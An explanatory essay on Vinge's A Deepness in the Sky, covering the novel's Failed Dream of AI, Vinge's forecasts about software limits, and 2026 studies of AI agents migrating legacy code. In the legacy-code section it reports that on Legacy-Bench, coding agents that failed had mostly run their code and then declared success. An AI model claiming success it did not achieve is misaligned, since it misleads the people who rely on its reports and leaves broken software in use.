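# Focus, Mindrot and the Failed Dream of Artificial Intelligence in Vernor Vinge's A Deepness in the Sky

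## What is A Deepness in the Sky about?

*A Deepness in the Sky* is a 1999 science fiction novel by the American writer Vernor Vinge (1944–2024). It is a loose prequel to his *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), set some 30,000 years earlier and sharing only one character. Two human expeditions arrive at the same remote star, where an alien species is about to wake from two centuries of hibernation. One expedition belongs to the Qeng Ho (pronounced "Chung Ho"), a culture of interstellar traders. The other belongs to the Emergents, an authoritarian society that turns people into obsessive, single-minded tools. The book won the Hugo Award for best novel and the John W. Campbell Memorial Award. It also won the Prometheus Award, a prize for libertarian science fiction (Libertarian Futurist Society, *Vinge, Andersen Win Prometheus Awards*, 2000).

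Vinge held a doctorate in mathematics and taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University until 2000, when, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, he retired to write full-time. Outside fiction he is best known for the idea of the Technological Singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would produce entities with greater than human intelligence within thirty years. Those entities would then drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, faster each time. He called this event the Singularity, "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". It might come through computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or biological improvement of the human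 brain. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

This belief makes it hard to write novels about the far future, as Vinge admitted in the same essay. He wrote that science fiction writers who extrapolated carefully had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", because past a certain point their extrapolations led only to the unknowable. In his own fiction, he avoided this problem by changing the physics. According to the novelist Walton (2011) in *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Vinge developed the universe of these books so that he could write about people who had never had a Singularity.

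Vinge divides the galaxy into Zones of Thought, where the laws of physics vary with distance from the centre and limit how intelligent anything can become. SF Encyclopedia describes four concentric zones. Intelligence cannot exist in the Unthinking Depths at the core. The Slow Zone around them contains Earth and permits only limited artificial intelligence and nothing faster than light. Further out, in the Beyond, machines can be superhuman and ships can travel faster than light. In the Transcend, at the outer edge, minds become something close to gods. *A Deepness in the Sky* takes place entirely in the Slow Zone, and its characters do not know that the zones exist. They know only that no one has made certain things work in thousands of years of trying.

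In the novel, the Failed Dreams are technologies that people hoped for but never achieved. True artificial intelligence is one of them, so every human society in the book, including the Qeng Ho, has to manage without intelligent machines. The Emergents use Focus as a substitute. They use a controlled brain infection to fix a person's whole attention on one specialty, then use that person as the intelligent component that nobody can build. In their slang, the Focused are "zipheads".

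### The two societies and the people

Civilizations on planets in this future rise, run out of room to improve, and collapse. hal@rain.org (1999) found this "a depressingly limited future" in *Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky*, posted to a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical technology. The Qeng Ho, who trade between these worlds, broadcast technical knowledge and standards to the fallen ones, partly from self-interest, since a world that recovers is a better customer. In *Interstellar travel, mercantile networks, bureaucracy and decentralization*, Stoddard and Grossberg note that the worst thing the Qeng Ho can say of a person is that he does not care about return business. The Emergents recovered from a dark age with the help of those broadcasts and now control three planets through Focus. By contrast with the Qeng Ho, Stoddard and Grossberg write, they see trade as closer to a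 vice than a virtue.

The characters who matter most for understanding Focus are these:

- Pham Nuwen made the Qeng Ho what they are and became their legend; he travels with the fleet as "Pham Trinli", a boastful old man whom nobody takes seriously.
- Ezr Vinh, nineteen at the start, is an apprentice trader whose family owns about a third of the expedition.
- Trixia Bonsol is a linguist from the planet Triland and the woman Ezr wants to marry; the Emergents make her a Focused translator.
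- Qiwi Lisolet, the gifted fourteen-year-old daughter of the deputy fleet captain, grows up during the story, and the Emergents' leader wins her trust by deceit.
- Tomas Nau is that leader, whom Strange Horizons called "the smiling deceiver"; he is a Podmaster, a member of the Emergents' small ruling caste.
- Ritser Brughel, Nau's sadistic deputy, is the only other Podmaster on the expedition.
- Anne Reynolt manages the Focused and is Focused herself; she once fought the Emergents for fifteen years, and this is her punishment.
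- Trud Silipan is an ordinary Emergent, neither ruler nor slave, who in Walton's description is just trying to live his life.
- Sherkaner Underhill is an inventor of genius among the aliens.

Reynolt's history comes out late in the book. Readers pieced it together in *Vinge's Focus Virus (was "A Deepness in the Sky")*, a long discussion on Usenet, an old system of public internet discussion groups. Muir (1999) began the discussion within days of the book's publication.

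### The banquet and the ambush

The OnOff star goes nearly dark for 215 of every 250 years. Its only planet, Arachna, then freezes, and the inhabitants sleep underground until the light returns. Humans call them Spiders because of their shape. They are only the third nonhuman intelligence anyone has found, and they had just discovered radio before the last darkness. *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky* (2023), Tor's reprint of the novel's opening, explains why the system is worth a voyage of many decades. It has no moon or comets, only the one planet and four rocks of solid diamond. Life is unlikely to have begun there on its own, so the Spiders may descend from a starfaring species, and whoever befriends them might gain that species' knowledge.

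The Qeng Ho fleet arrives first, with faster ships and more scholars. The Emergents come in close behind with twice the tonnage, including the heavy lifters that both sides need to raise water and ore from the planet. The Qeng Ho notice that Emergent automation is strange and possibly better than their own, and Focus later turns out to be the reason. Neither side trusts the other. The Emergents invite a hundred Qeng Ho to dinner, where Nau proposes a joint landing and ends his toast with "May there be a greater focus in the future."

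Trixia comes away uneasy. She has heard turns of speech that belong to people used to owning other people, and she tells Ezr that happy people did not make the paintings on the walls, which are landscapes exact down to the single blade of grass. Ezr replies that an advanced society cannot run on slaves, because technical people do bad work without "their wholehearted cooperation". He would probably be right about any other society, but Focus removes this obstacle by making people want nothing except to do their work.

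The Qeng Ho leaders, meanwhile, cannot agree on whether to accept the joint operation, keep the crews separate and reveal themselves to the Spiders early, go home, or attack first. To break the deadlock, they call in Ezr, who has no vote or experience but represents an owner. He advises them to stay and be ready for treachery.

The Emergents have already infected their Qeng Ho guests with mindrot at the banquet. The virus began as a devastating plague on the Emergents' home world, and they later learned to control it. They time their attack for when the symptoms appear, and the disease cripples the Qeng Ho crews. The Qeng Ho still do more damage than the Emergents expected. Nau wins the battle, but neither fleet can now get home. The survivors' only way out is to wait for the Spiders to wake and develop an industrial civilization, then use it to repair the ships.

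### Decades of waiting

The wait takes up most of the book. To stretch their lives and supplies, people spend much of the wait in suspended animation and wake in shifts. Nau has many of the captured Qeng Ho Focused, Trixia among them, and keeps the others under constant surveillance. Ezr, one of the few senior Qeng Ho left, becomes the go-between for the conquerors and the conquered. Brown (2017), in *Science Fiction with Something for Everyone*, describes how Reynolt secures his cooperation by promising him that Trixia's Focus is reversible. The two peoples also begin to mix. The Qeng Ho trade among themselves and with their captors, as they would anywhere, and the habit slowly catches on among the Emergents.

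A second story runs in parallel on the planet. Before the star relights, Underhill builds a suit that lets a Spider move about in the deadly cold. He crosses the frozen land with a few soldiers and spreads a black compound over an enemy supply depot, so that the first sunlight destroys the depot. The raid makes him a hero and gives him the freedom to invent. He marries Victory Smith, the head of his country's military intelligence, and sets out to end his people's dependence on their star. He reasons that with atomic power the Spiders could stay awake through the dark and eventually leave the planet. A "deepness" is the shelter in which Spiders hibernate, and the title is Underhill's phrase for the home he hopes they will find in space.

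His program has enemies, including a religious faction that uses a scandal against him. He and Smith are raising children born out of season, though custom allows Spiders to be born only at the start of a bright period. By the time the star is due to dim again, rival Spider nations have nuclear weapons.

Readers often remark on how human the Spiders seem, with their cosy rooms, arguments on the radio and names like Victory Smith. Brown at first considered this a weakness, then saw that it was part of the plot. The humans in orbit know the Spiders only through their Focused translators, and when they land, they find ladders and dark lairs instead of the stairs and bright, airy rooms they had imagined.

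### Two conspiracies

Pham Nuwen has been pretending to be a fool since before the ambush. He knows of capabilities hidden in the code of the Qeng Ho's old systems, and he uses them to get inside the Emergents' security. He also needs help from Ezr, who by now despairs of his position and joins the plot.

Pham and Ezr disagree about Focus. Pham has wanted all his life to found an interstellar civilization that would not fall apart every few centuries. Focus, which his enemies control, might make that possible, so he means to keep it. Ezr confronts him when he realizes this. Pham has meanwhile learned more about the people Focus has consumed, and he gives up the idea. The two go on with the revolt.

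Unknown to either of them, a small group of Spiders around Underhill detected the humans years earlier and has also been secretly working against the Emergents through the Focused translators.

At the climax, the Emergents try to start a nuclear war on Arachna so they can take control of the Spiders in the aftermath. Pham and Ezr turn the Emergents' systems against them while the Spiders spring a trap of their own, and together they overthrow the Podmasters.

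### The ending

The survivors of both human fleets form one group and open trade with the Spiders. Reynolt, free of Focus, begins bringing others out of it. The ending is happy, but less so for Ezr. Trixia recovers enough to look after herself and care about people again, but, as the readers in Muir's thread observed, she wants to remain partly Focused on the Spiders and does not love him.

Pham announces that he will go to the Emergent worlds and free every Focused person there, and he and Reynolt prepare to set out for the home planet. If he survives, he intends to travel on to the centre of the galaxy. He has seen diamond rocks, a star that switches on and off, and a substance on Arachna that defies gravity. He reasons that a greater civilization must have made them and guesses that it lies where the stars are thickest.

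In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, a being from the Transcend restores a long-dead Pham Nuwen to life. The two versions of Pham do not match perfectly. Peterson (1999), in *Deepness in the Sky comments*, complained that the Pham of that book gives his age as sixty-seven and describes himself as a captain who kept losing his fortune, whereas this one is centuries old and a figure on the scale of Napoleon. Lydia Nickerson, replying in the same thread, thought the difference natural, because other people see a triumph where Pham sees an essential failure, and in the earlier book he is also missing memories and has reasons to hide his weaknesses.

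According to the SF Encyclopedia, the OnOff star lies close to the border between the Slow Zone and the Beyond, where the Failed Dreams come true. The Spiders and their visitors are therefore within reach of the Beyond throughout the novel, but on his last voyage Pham sets course in the opposite direction, toward the Unthinking Depths.

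## Why does artificial intelligence never succeed in the novel?

Pham sets course for the wrong part of the galaxy because no human in the book knows that the limits of technology differ from place to place. Most assume that what nobody has managed in thousands of years is impossible. In *So High, So Low, So Many Things to Know*, Walton lists true AI, faster-than-light travel and nanotechnology among the Failed Dreams. By nanotechnology she means the general assembler, a machine that could build almost anything from atoms. An earlier piece she wrote for the online magazine Reactor also lists really good life extension. People in the book live about five hundred years, so the hope must have been for something closer to immortality. Walton's *A Finite Future* (2011) adds machine translation and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer.

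The Qeng Ho have good automation, but it can't fully do some humble jobs. In *Read Two Chapters From Vernor Vinge’s A Deepness in the Sky*, Ezr spends a shift cleaning the bacterial filters under the fleet's hydroponic ponds. Machines could do most of the work, but it includes "judgment calls that eluded the best automation", so an apprentice draws the samples by hand and nearly makes two mistakes.

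### A good inference with a false conclusion

The characters have strong evidence for their pessimism. In an interview with Prometheus (1999), the newsletter of the Libertarian Futurist Society, Vinge put the main action about 8,000 years from now. By then people have started hundreds of separate histories on different worlds, and they keep good records. The Qeng Ho have searched through the golden ages of a hundred civilizations. If any had built a thinking machine, the Qeng Ho would surely have heard of it and be selling it now. Ezr specializes in the Dawn Age, roughly our own time, when people were discovering everything for the first time. He thinks no later age has matched its high dreams or its naïveté.

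The characters believe AI is impossible because hundreds of societies, with different cultures and motives, have failed to build it over thousands of years. That is much stronger evidence than one society's failure, which might be due to a lack of money, talent or interest. But all of these societies tried in the Slow Zone, and AI is possible elsewhere in the galaxy. Similarly, people who had only boiled water at sea level could do it a million more times without learning that it boils at a lower temperature on a mountaintop.

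It is hard to see how the characters could have corrected their mistake, and Walton makes the same point in *A Finite Future* when she asks, "how could they guess?" Vinge told Prometheus that a superhuman being that entered the Slow Zone would die, suspend operations or become dumber, so a visitor from outside could hardly demonstrate the mistake. The best clues are the oddities around the OnOff star, and even Pham, who sees what they mean, guesses wrong about where they point.

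The Spiders have no such history. Walton points out in the same essay that they are in the middle of a technological explosion like ours and have not yet run into any limits. They happily accept antigravity when they come across it. When they make contact with the Focused translators, they assume the translators are artificial intelligences in revolt against their makers.

A reader commenting on Walton's first 2011 essay found an early clue to this. In one scene Ezr tells Trixia that she is a human being, not a machine. She does not react until ten or fifteen seconds later, when she looks up in surprise and asks, "Really? I'm not a machine?" The human habitat is about five light-seconds from Arachna, so a signal takes about ten seconds to go there and back. The commenter concluded that Trixia was passing on the words of someone on the planet, who had thought he was talking to an automatic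 translator.

The Spiders mistake Trixia for a machine, which is reasonable because she does nothing except translate and nothing in their experience rules out a machine that could do so. A Qeng Ho trader in their place would have guessed sooner that she was a person, because he believes nobody can build such a machine. He would have been right about Trixia, even though such machines can be built a short distance away.

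Readers of *A Fire Upon the Deep* know all this from the start. SF Encyclopedia describes a dramatic irony that lasts throughout the novel, because the reader knows what the characters will never discover, including that Underhill might have found joy in the Beyond next door. The irony deepens at the end, when the humans choose their next destination. Walton argued in Reactor that the book would not be a tragedy if it stood alone. She compared Pham's last voyage to the end of the film *Far From Heaven*, set in the segregated United States of the 1950s. Its black hero leaves the white woman he loves and takes a train south from Hartford. Walton wanted him to cross the platform and go to Montreal, where the couple could have married. She wrote that Vinge produces the same feeling "without a word about it in the book".

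Thinking machines are common in the universe Vinge invented, but the people in this novel happen to live where such machines do not work. A reader who knows only this book may think Vinge considered them impossible in principle.

### Life under the ceiling

Vinge thought that a civilization stuck at this level would have trouble lasting, even if its people were sensible. In the Prometheus interview he described one that Pham comes to rescue. Its people are well educated and understand the value of free trade, and they face no invaders or natural catastrophe. They keep using their resources more efficiently, with just-in-time inventories and less and less slack, until a small breakdown can do great damage. They know the danger and hope to work their way out of it. Meanwhile, special interest groups use their freedom to win guild-like rules for themselves, and the society becomes less flexible.

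Vinge granted that Pham had saved a few billion lives there, but pointed out that even a perfect rescue would only put the civilization back on track for the disaster it had been close to. He called this "a very discouraging conclusion" and said he did not know whether it was true of real societies.

This explains why the lack of AI matters so much to Pham, whose dream of a lasting civilization keeps running into the same limit. Alex Groce, a software engineering researcher at Oregon State University, calls the impossibility of AI in the novel "a sorrow and a threat to human potential" and says it tempts Pham to consider monstrous remedies.

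### How the dreams could fail on Earth

Vinge did not believe in the Zones, but he had an account of how AI might fail in the real world, and he gave a short version of it in an April 1999 interview for Salon's *Vernor Vinge, online prophet*. He said the novel shows a universe in which the technological optimists are wrong. Computers there get smarter up to a certain level, but beyond it there are always things they cannot do. He suspected that most people already believed they lived in such a universe. He explained the limit by saying that "very large software problems can't be solved." Groce traces this pessimism to "No Silver Bullet", an essay by the software engineer Frederick Brooks. Vinge told Salon that complexity was the main obstacle to intelligent computers, though he did not rule them out.

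When an ambitious software project fails in the Slow Zone, as such projects often do on Earth, its programmers have no way to tell whether the cause was bad engineering or the Zone's physical limits.

Vinge intended the resemblance. When the Prometheus interviewer remarked that the Failed Dreams point out of the Slow Zone, he agreed and added that they also point backwards, to our own time. He said that if the Singularity does not happen, the things technology enthusiasts now talk about will look like failed dreams in seventy years or so.

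He worked this out in more detail in a talk on 15 February 2007 for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called the resulting period the "Age of Failed Dreams". It comes about like this:

1. Programming remains a branch of engineering. Nobody works out how to "do the software" for a mind.
2. Hardware keeps getting better, and people start bigger projects to exploit it. The projects fail more and more spectacularly, until no amount of money can disguise the failure and the sponsors have to walk away. Long Now's *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), a summary of the talk, mentions failures of this kind at the FBI, the US tax service and air traffic control.
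3. Attempts at total automation go wrong too. A human controller's mistake sometimes makes aircraft collide, but one software error in a system that runs without people could send twelve planes into the same spot at once.
4. Nobody can make proper use of more advanced hardware, so demand for it falls and manufacturers slow down. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of what a chip can hold, fails even though no physical barrier is in sight.
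5. Basic research in materials science stagnates, partly because researchers no longer get new generations of computers to help them. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage holds out longest. People end up with wonderful entertainment and some enormous databases that they lack the software to exploit.
6. Strong AI, a machine with general intelligence like a person's, never arrives. Neither do the nanotechnology assemblers that would have depended on it.

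Vinge pictured the year 2040, with old nerds wandering around their retirement homes and asking where the Singularity is.

This argument depends mostly on the fall in demand for hardware. As long as chips keep improving, programmers get another chance with each new generation, and a run of failures is only a delay. The failure becomes permanent when chips stop improving, which in Vinge's account happens because customers no longer think new ones are worth buying, not because engineers reach a technical limit.

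That makes the argument easy to attack. People might keep paying for faster chips for other reasons, such as the entertainment that Vinge himself expected to flourish, or a single large success could bring the money back. The chain is plausible enough as an account of one bad century on Earth, but it is much harder to believe of hundreds of civilizations over 8,000 years, any of which could have started investing again. The novel needs the Zones to explain that longer failure, because physics can make every attempt fail, however rich or determined the people are.

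Vinge saw several ways history could go after the Age of Failed Dreams. In one, which he called the Wheel of Time, civilization repeatedly falls and recovers, and he gave *A Deepness in the Sky* as an example. He feared that the Wheel of Time was much more plausible than his hopeful alternative, a long Golden Age.

### The logarithmic law

Two years before that talk, Vinge had put the weakness of software into something like a formula. In a lecture for USENIX, an association of computing professionals, Vinge (2005), in *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, proposed "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law". The name borrows from the saying that anything that can go wrong will. Under this law the greatest effectiveness a software system can reach grows in proportion to the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, by which he meant things like speed, bandwidth and memory. Write E for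 the software's effectiveness, H for the hardware's and k for a constant:

E = k log H

Vinge gave no units or data, so the numbers here only illustrate the shape. In this example, logarithms are base ten, and hardware starts at H = 10³ and doubles every two years.

| Hardware, H | Software, E | Years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 3k | 0 |
| 10⁶ | 6k | about 20 |
| 10¹² | 12k | about 60 |
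| 10²⁴ | 24k | about 140 |

To double E the first time, hardware has to become a thousand times better. To double it again, hardware has to become a million times better, and the time after that a million million times.

The last column shows that this does not lead to stagnation. E rises by 3k every twenty years. Because E depends on the logarithm of H, it grows linearly when H grows exponentially. If H doubles every two years, E grows by about 0.15k a year, and it will eventually reach any fixed target if the doubling continues. If a thinking machine needs E = 12k, programmers in this example get there in about sixty years.

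So the logarithmic law cannot prevent AI unless hardware also stops improving. Vinge's own scenarios reflect this. He placed *A Deepness in the Sky* under "Legacy Software Forever", in which hardware growth levels off, and set the story thousands of years after hardware and software reached equilibrium. In his Singularity scenario, hardware keeps growing exponentially long enough to create our successors.

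The law does suggest why hardware might stop improving. Each further step in E takes ten times as much hardware as the step before, and at some point buyers may decide the next step is not worth the price. Vinge listed more and more bloated software "with less and less payoff" among the symptoms of this future.

Twenty years later Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used the same formula to argue for the opposite outcome. His *Three Observations* (2025) opens with the claim that an AI model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Those resources are mainly computing power and data. Altman argued that the social and economic value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially, and he therefore saw no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop soon. He and Vinge describe the same relationship between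 resources and intelligence, but they differ over whether anyone will keep paying for more. Altman had an interest in the answer because his company needed the investment, but what people pay can be measured.

### The forecast in 2026

Vinge's chain of events requires customers to lose interest in better hardware, but so far they are still paying for it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, reports in its listing *Our latest work* that the AI company Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The group also reported in November 2026 that demand for AI chips continues to outstrip supply.

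The constant in his law has also changed. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated for Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the price of computing power. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, put the drop at roughly 725-fold.

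In the formula, E has stayed the same while the hardware needed to reach it has shrunk, so k must have risen. Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, but cheaper chips alone cannot explain such a fall. People have become much better at using their hardware, and the Age of Failed Dreams depends on that never happening.

Large software projects have also begun to succeed in ways that Vinge's 1999 remark to Salon would have ruled out. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Over 24 days, staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also had to resolve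 34 noteworthy departures from the published record.

This is a very large software problem, and it was a convenient choice because Lean accepts or rejects each proof, so the agents could always find out whether they had succeeded. Vinge had drawn a similar distinction in his 2005 talk between programs that people can prove correct, which he expected to remain a narrow class, and what he called "Mongo Projects". These are huge systems that customers badly want but can describe only vaguely, though they are sure they will recognize success. Air traffic control and tax collection are closer to Mongo Projects.

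The record is more mixed on less clearly defined work. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that its staff had tried six leading models on real tasks from their own jobs, and that none met the standard they set for an employee. This gives some support to the idea that judgment is harder to automate than proof. But it is far from the failure Vinge imagines in the Age of Failed Dreams, in which sponsors give up and the money goes elsewhere.

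Vinge had seen that the first assumption in his argument, that people would go on engineering software by hand, might not hold. In 2005 he suggested that programming might turn into "an exercise in training/teaching", and thought that hardware might now be good enough for neural networks, programs that learn from examples. He listed this among the signs of an approaching Singularity. Today's AI models are neural networks, and their makers train them much as he imagined.

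Vinge never thought the novel's world was more likely than a Singularity. In the 2005 talk he advised programmers to distrust any single grand projection, work out several scenarios and watch for symptoms of each. He called the Singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future, and said much the same at the start of his 2007 talk on how it might fail to happen. In an interview that Walton quotes in *A Finite Future*, he said he would be surprised if it had not come by 2030, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war. Walton, writing in 2011, thought the idea "completely kooky" and remarked that her computer seemed dumber than the one she owned in 1993.

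## How do the Qeng Ho live with software they cannot replace?

The Qeng Ho have no thinking machines, so they run their ships on programs that people have written over thousands of years. akkartik.name's *Software archeology in a mature programming environment* (2014) reprints a passage from the novel in which the young Pham learns to work with these programs. He grew up in a castle on Canberra, a fallen colony world, where a creek had exposed the wrecks of ancient flying machines in the rubbish heap. Some of the software aboard the starship *Reprise* is five thousand years old, but unlike those machines, it still works. His shipmate Sura finds this both wonderful and horrible.

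Pham is training as a programmer-archaeologist, a specialist who finds, understands and adapts old programs. Sura gives him an example. The ship is short of the fluid that cools its coldsleep coffins, where the crew lie in suspended animation, and nobody on Canberra sells any. She wants to move the coffins next to the aft hull, where they can radiate their heat away, but the ship lacks the proper equipment for this. She searches the archive and finds a temperature control package that people in similar trouble hacked together five hundred years earlier, after a war in the Torma system. It is "almost precisely" what she needs.

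Working with this old software is skilled and dangerous. Sura has already spent four days hunting for one problem in the coldsleep automation. The layers of software were written for very different situations, and the inconsistencies sometimes kill someone. According to the novel, the most common accidents in spaceflight are caused by ancient, misused programs.

Pham proposes rewriting all the software. Bret Trinli replies that people have tried, and that Pham and a thousand friends would need about a century to reproduce even the top levels of the fleet's code. The new system would have its own inconsistencies, and it still wouldn't work with all the old applications that somebody might need now and then.

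Running old applications is the harder problem to solve. Better tools could shorten the century a rewrite would take, but even a well-designed new system would be no use to Sura if it could not run the Torma package.

She calls this a "mature programming environment". Hardware has reached its final limit, and after centuries of work there is more important code than anyone can put in order. In his USENIX talk, Vinge (2005) predicted much the same for Earth if hardware levelled off. Programmers would have to choose, even more than now, between "software archeology and re-inventing the wheel", though naive ones might be relieved at first, thinking they finally had time to do things right.

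### A clock that starts in the wrong place

The Qeng Ho measure time in seconds, because days and years mean little to people who travel between planets. A small program counts them one by one, underneath some very complex corrections. The count began at the zero second of an early operating system, though it supposedly began "about fifteen million seconds" earlier, when a human first stepped on the Moon.

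That system is Unix, which programmers at Bell Labs began developing in 1969. Unix computers store the time as the number of seconds since midnight, Universal Time, at the start of 1 January 1970. Neil Armstrong stepped onto the Moon at 02:56 on 21 July 1969, which is 164 days earlier, less 2 hours and 56 minutes:

164 × 86,400 − 10,560 = 14,159,040 seconds

The true gap is therefore about 14.2 million seconds, and the novel's round figure is some ten days too long.

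The wrong starting point does no harm as long as every program uses the same counter. If a programmer moved it back to the Moon landing, the new clock would run 164 days ahead of every program that still used the old one. It is safer to leave the mistake alone and make sure somebody knows about it.

### Brooks's argument

Groce thinks the plot requires Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet* (1986) to be correct "with a vengeance". The essay divides the difficulties of software into essence and accident, terms Brooks took from Aristotle. The essential work is deciding what a program must do and how its data and rules fit together. The accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and getting a machine to run them.

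If accidental work takes up a fraction *a* of all effort, an invention that removed it completely would make programmers faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*)

If *a* were one half, they would work twice as fast. A tenfold gain would require *a* to be nine tenths. Brooks doubted that it was nearly that high, because earlier inventions had already dealt with the worst of the accidental difficulties. High-level programming languages alone had raised productivity at least fivefold, by most estimates. He concluded that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade.

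Brooks attributed some of the essential difficulty of software to conformity. A program has to fit other programs and human institutions that different people designed at different times, often for no good reason. Pham's rewrite would not help, because redesigning the program alone cannot remove that complexity.

Brooks's most radical suggestion was to buy software instead of writing it, since a second copy costs almost nothing. The Qeng Ho have taken this to its limit, with an archive so large that it probably contains almost any program they want.

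But Brooks claimed much less than the novel's premise requires. He ruled out a single sudden jump, but expected disciplined effort in many areas to produce a tenfold gain eventually. Gains like that ought to add up over thousands of years. Vinge prevents this by stopping hardware progress and ruling out AI, which Groce considers the only plausible silver bullet in the novel's scheme. Brooks expected little from AI. He thought the hard part of programming was "deciding what to say, not saying it", and did not see how the AI of his day would help with that.

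Brooks also blamed complexity for security holes, since nobody can picture every state a large program might get into. Groce thought of Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software disclosed in 2014, and imagined centuries' worth of such holes. Pham eventually benefits because his enemies adopt the Qeng Ho's localizers without knowing what is hidden in the code.

### How Namqem collapses

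Software can also help bring down a civilization in the novel. Namqem is the over-optimized society that Pham comes to rescue. Its government leaves the economy to free enterprise and distributed automation, which gets a little better every decade. Each improvement uses up some spare capacity. The crowded moons have the best networks in human space, but so much depends on them that they have become a choke point.

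Special interests also make Namqem's rules harder to change, which Vinge called "creeping ossification" in the Prometheus interview. He credited the idea to an economist whose name he had forgotten, almost certainly Mancur Olson, whom the novel mentions. Such a society has few spare parts and cannot easily change its routines, so a small breakdown spreads.

Manheim, in *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, describes a similar danger in the real world and gives a simple model of it. If a civilization needs all of *N* systems to work, and system *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, the chance that something essential fails is

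1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F_N)

If a hundred independent systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. If each system has an independent and equally reliable spare, so that both must fail before anyone notices, the chance of a noticeable failure drops to about 1%. Someone looking for savings could remove the spares one at a time, and each removal would add less than one percentage point to the risk.

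Competition discourages companies from keeping spare capacity. A company that keeps it pays for it every year, and the blog post *Complexity and Society* points out that a leaner rival may drive that company out of business before a crisis comes. Manheim adds that the most a company can lose is its own existence, so it has too little reason to protect everyone else.

Spares may also be less independent than they look. Manheim gives the example of carmakers that had tried to reduce their supply risks. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, they discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory.

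Still, engineers can build resilience if somebody pays for it, as Manheim says they did with computer networks. Namqem's people know the danger and have the money, which makes their failure harder to believe. Vinge was not sure of the idea either, and told Prometheus he prayed it was wrong. In the novel, some characters later claim that things would not have been much worse without the Qeng Ho.

Namqem's collapse fits the pattern of falls and recoveries that Vinge called the Wheel of Time in his 2007 talk. He expected huge disasters sooner or later, even with the best planning. But he thought we knew almost nothing about how deep or long such cycles would be, except that the worst could probably kill everyone on Earth. He said the most enduringly important people in the novel are archaeologists and "software dumpster divers". They matter because a recovering society can use old programs long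 before it could write its own.

Vinge's remedy was to found self-sufficient settlements away from Earth that could share their experience by radio. The Qeng Ho already do this between the stars. It helps fallen worlds recover faster, but it has not kept worlds from falling, which is what Pham wants.

### Old code in 2026

Programmers today face a milder version of the Qeng Ho's problem. COBOL, a business programming language from around 1960, still supports more than 40% of online banking systems, according to OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026). The people who wrote such systems have often left, and their reasons for writing the code as they did have been lost. Unlike the Qeng Ho, today's programmers can ask an AI model to read the code.

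AI models read legacy code fairly well. *LegacyCodeBench* (Nikita and Maruthavanan, 2026) found that their understanding of COBOL fell by at most 9% from the simplest programs to the most complex. In *AgentModernize* (2026), a system of several AI agents recovered 92.3% of the business rules on a reference list, but writing the replacement code was the bottleneck.

Tests of rewriting show the same weakness. In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) asked Claude Code, an AI programming agent, to move each of twelve features of a shopping mall management system from Visual Basic 6 to C# without human feedback. The system had been in use for over twenty years. Alves, who maintains it, then checked how many of the old rules and database operations the new code kept. The average was 92% for simple features and 47% for the two most complex ones.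 Those two cost about $10 each to move, or roughly a tenth of a cent per line of old code.

The agent in that study used Opus 4.6, which newer models have overtaken, but exact copies are still rare. In Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026), models rewrote whole programs in another language, and the results were checked with tests the models had not seen. At the end of October, the best model passed 69.83% of the tests. Only Claude Fable 5 had fully reproduced any of the command-line programs, doing so in 6 of 120 migrations. Vals AI has since revised the tests.

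People can close some of the gap by running the old and new programs side by side. Lingamneni (2026), in *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration*, used AI agents to search for inputs that would reach obscure parts of three COBOL programs. The Java versions matched the originals in every accepted test, though the longest program had only 4,114 lines. Mistral's *Modernizing complex legacy code with AI agents* reports the company's own success with a larger program, a physics simulator with 40,000 lines of Fortran 77 and no test suite. Mistral's staff and agents moved it to C++. They documented the old code, compared the numerical results and had people review the work.

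Bret's estimate of a century of labour now looks much too high for a society that has AI. His worry about compatibility holds up better, because most of these rewrites are not quite compatible. They are also easier than building something new, because somebody did what Brooks calls the essential work long ago and the old program is there to check against.

Repairing old code in place may carry more risk. *Legacy-Bench* is a test by Factory, a company that sells coding agents. In 97% of the cases where the agents failed, they had compiled and run their code and then declared success. Factory tested models that are now out of date, but this kind of mistake is how a misused program ends up in a coldsleep system.

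Researchers have little realistic production COBOL to test on, and better measurements will have to wait until they have more. *Spec2COBOLRot* (2026) proposes using AI agents to generate such code, including its decay.

For now, AI does much of the programmer-archaeologist's searching and reading, but people have more to check and must still decide which oddities to keep. A faithful copy of the Qeng Ho clock would preserve its wrong starting point, and a programmer who corrected it would need to know what else relied on it.

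There will also be more code to maintain. A person reading one line a second, eight hours every day, would need about four years to finish the Lean code that Axiom Math's agents wrote in 24 days. A computer has checked those proofs, but most software gets no such check.

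## How does Focus turn a person into a tool?

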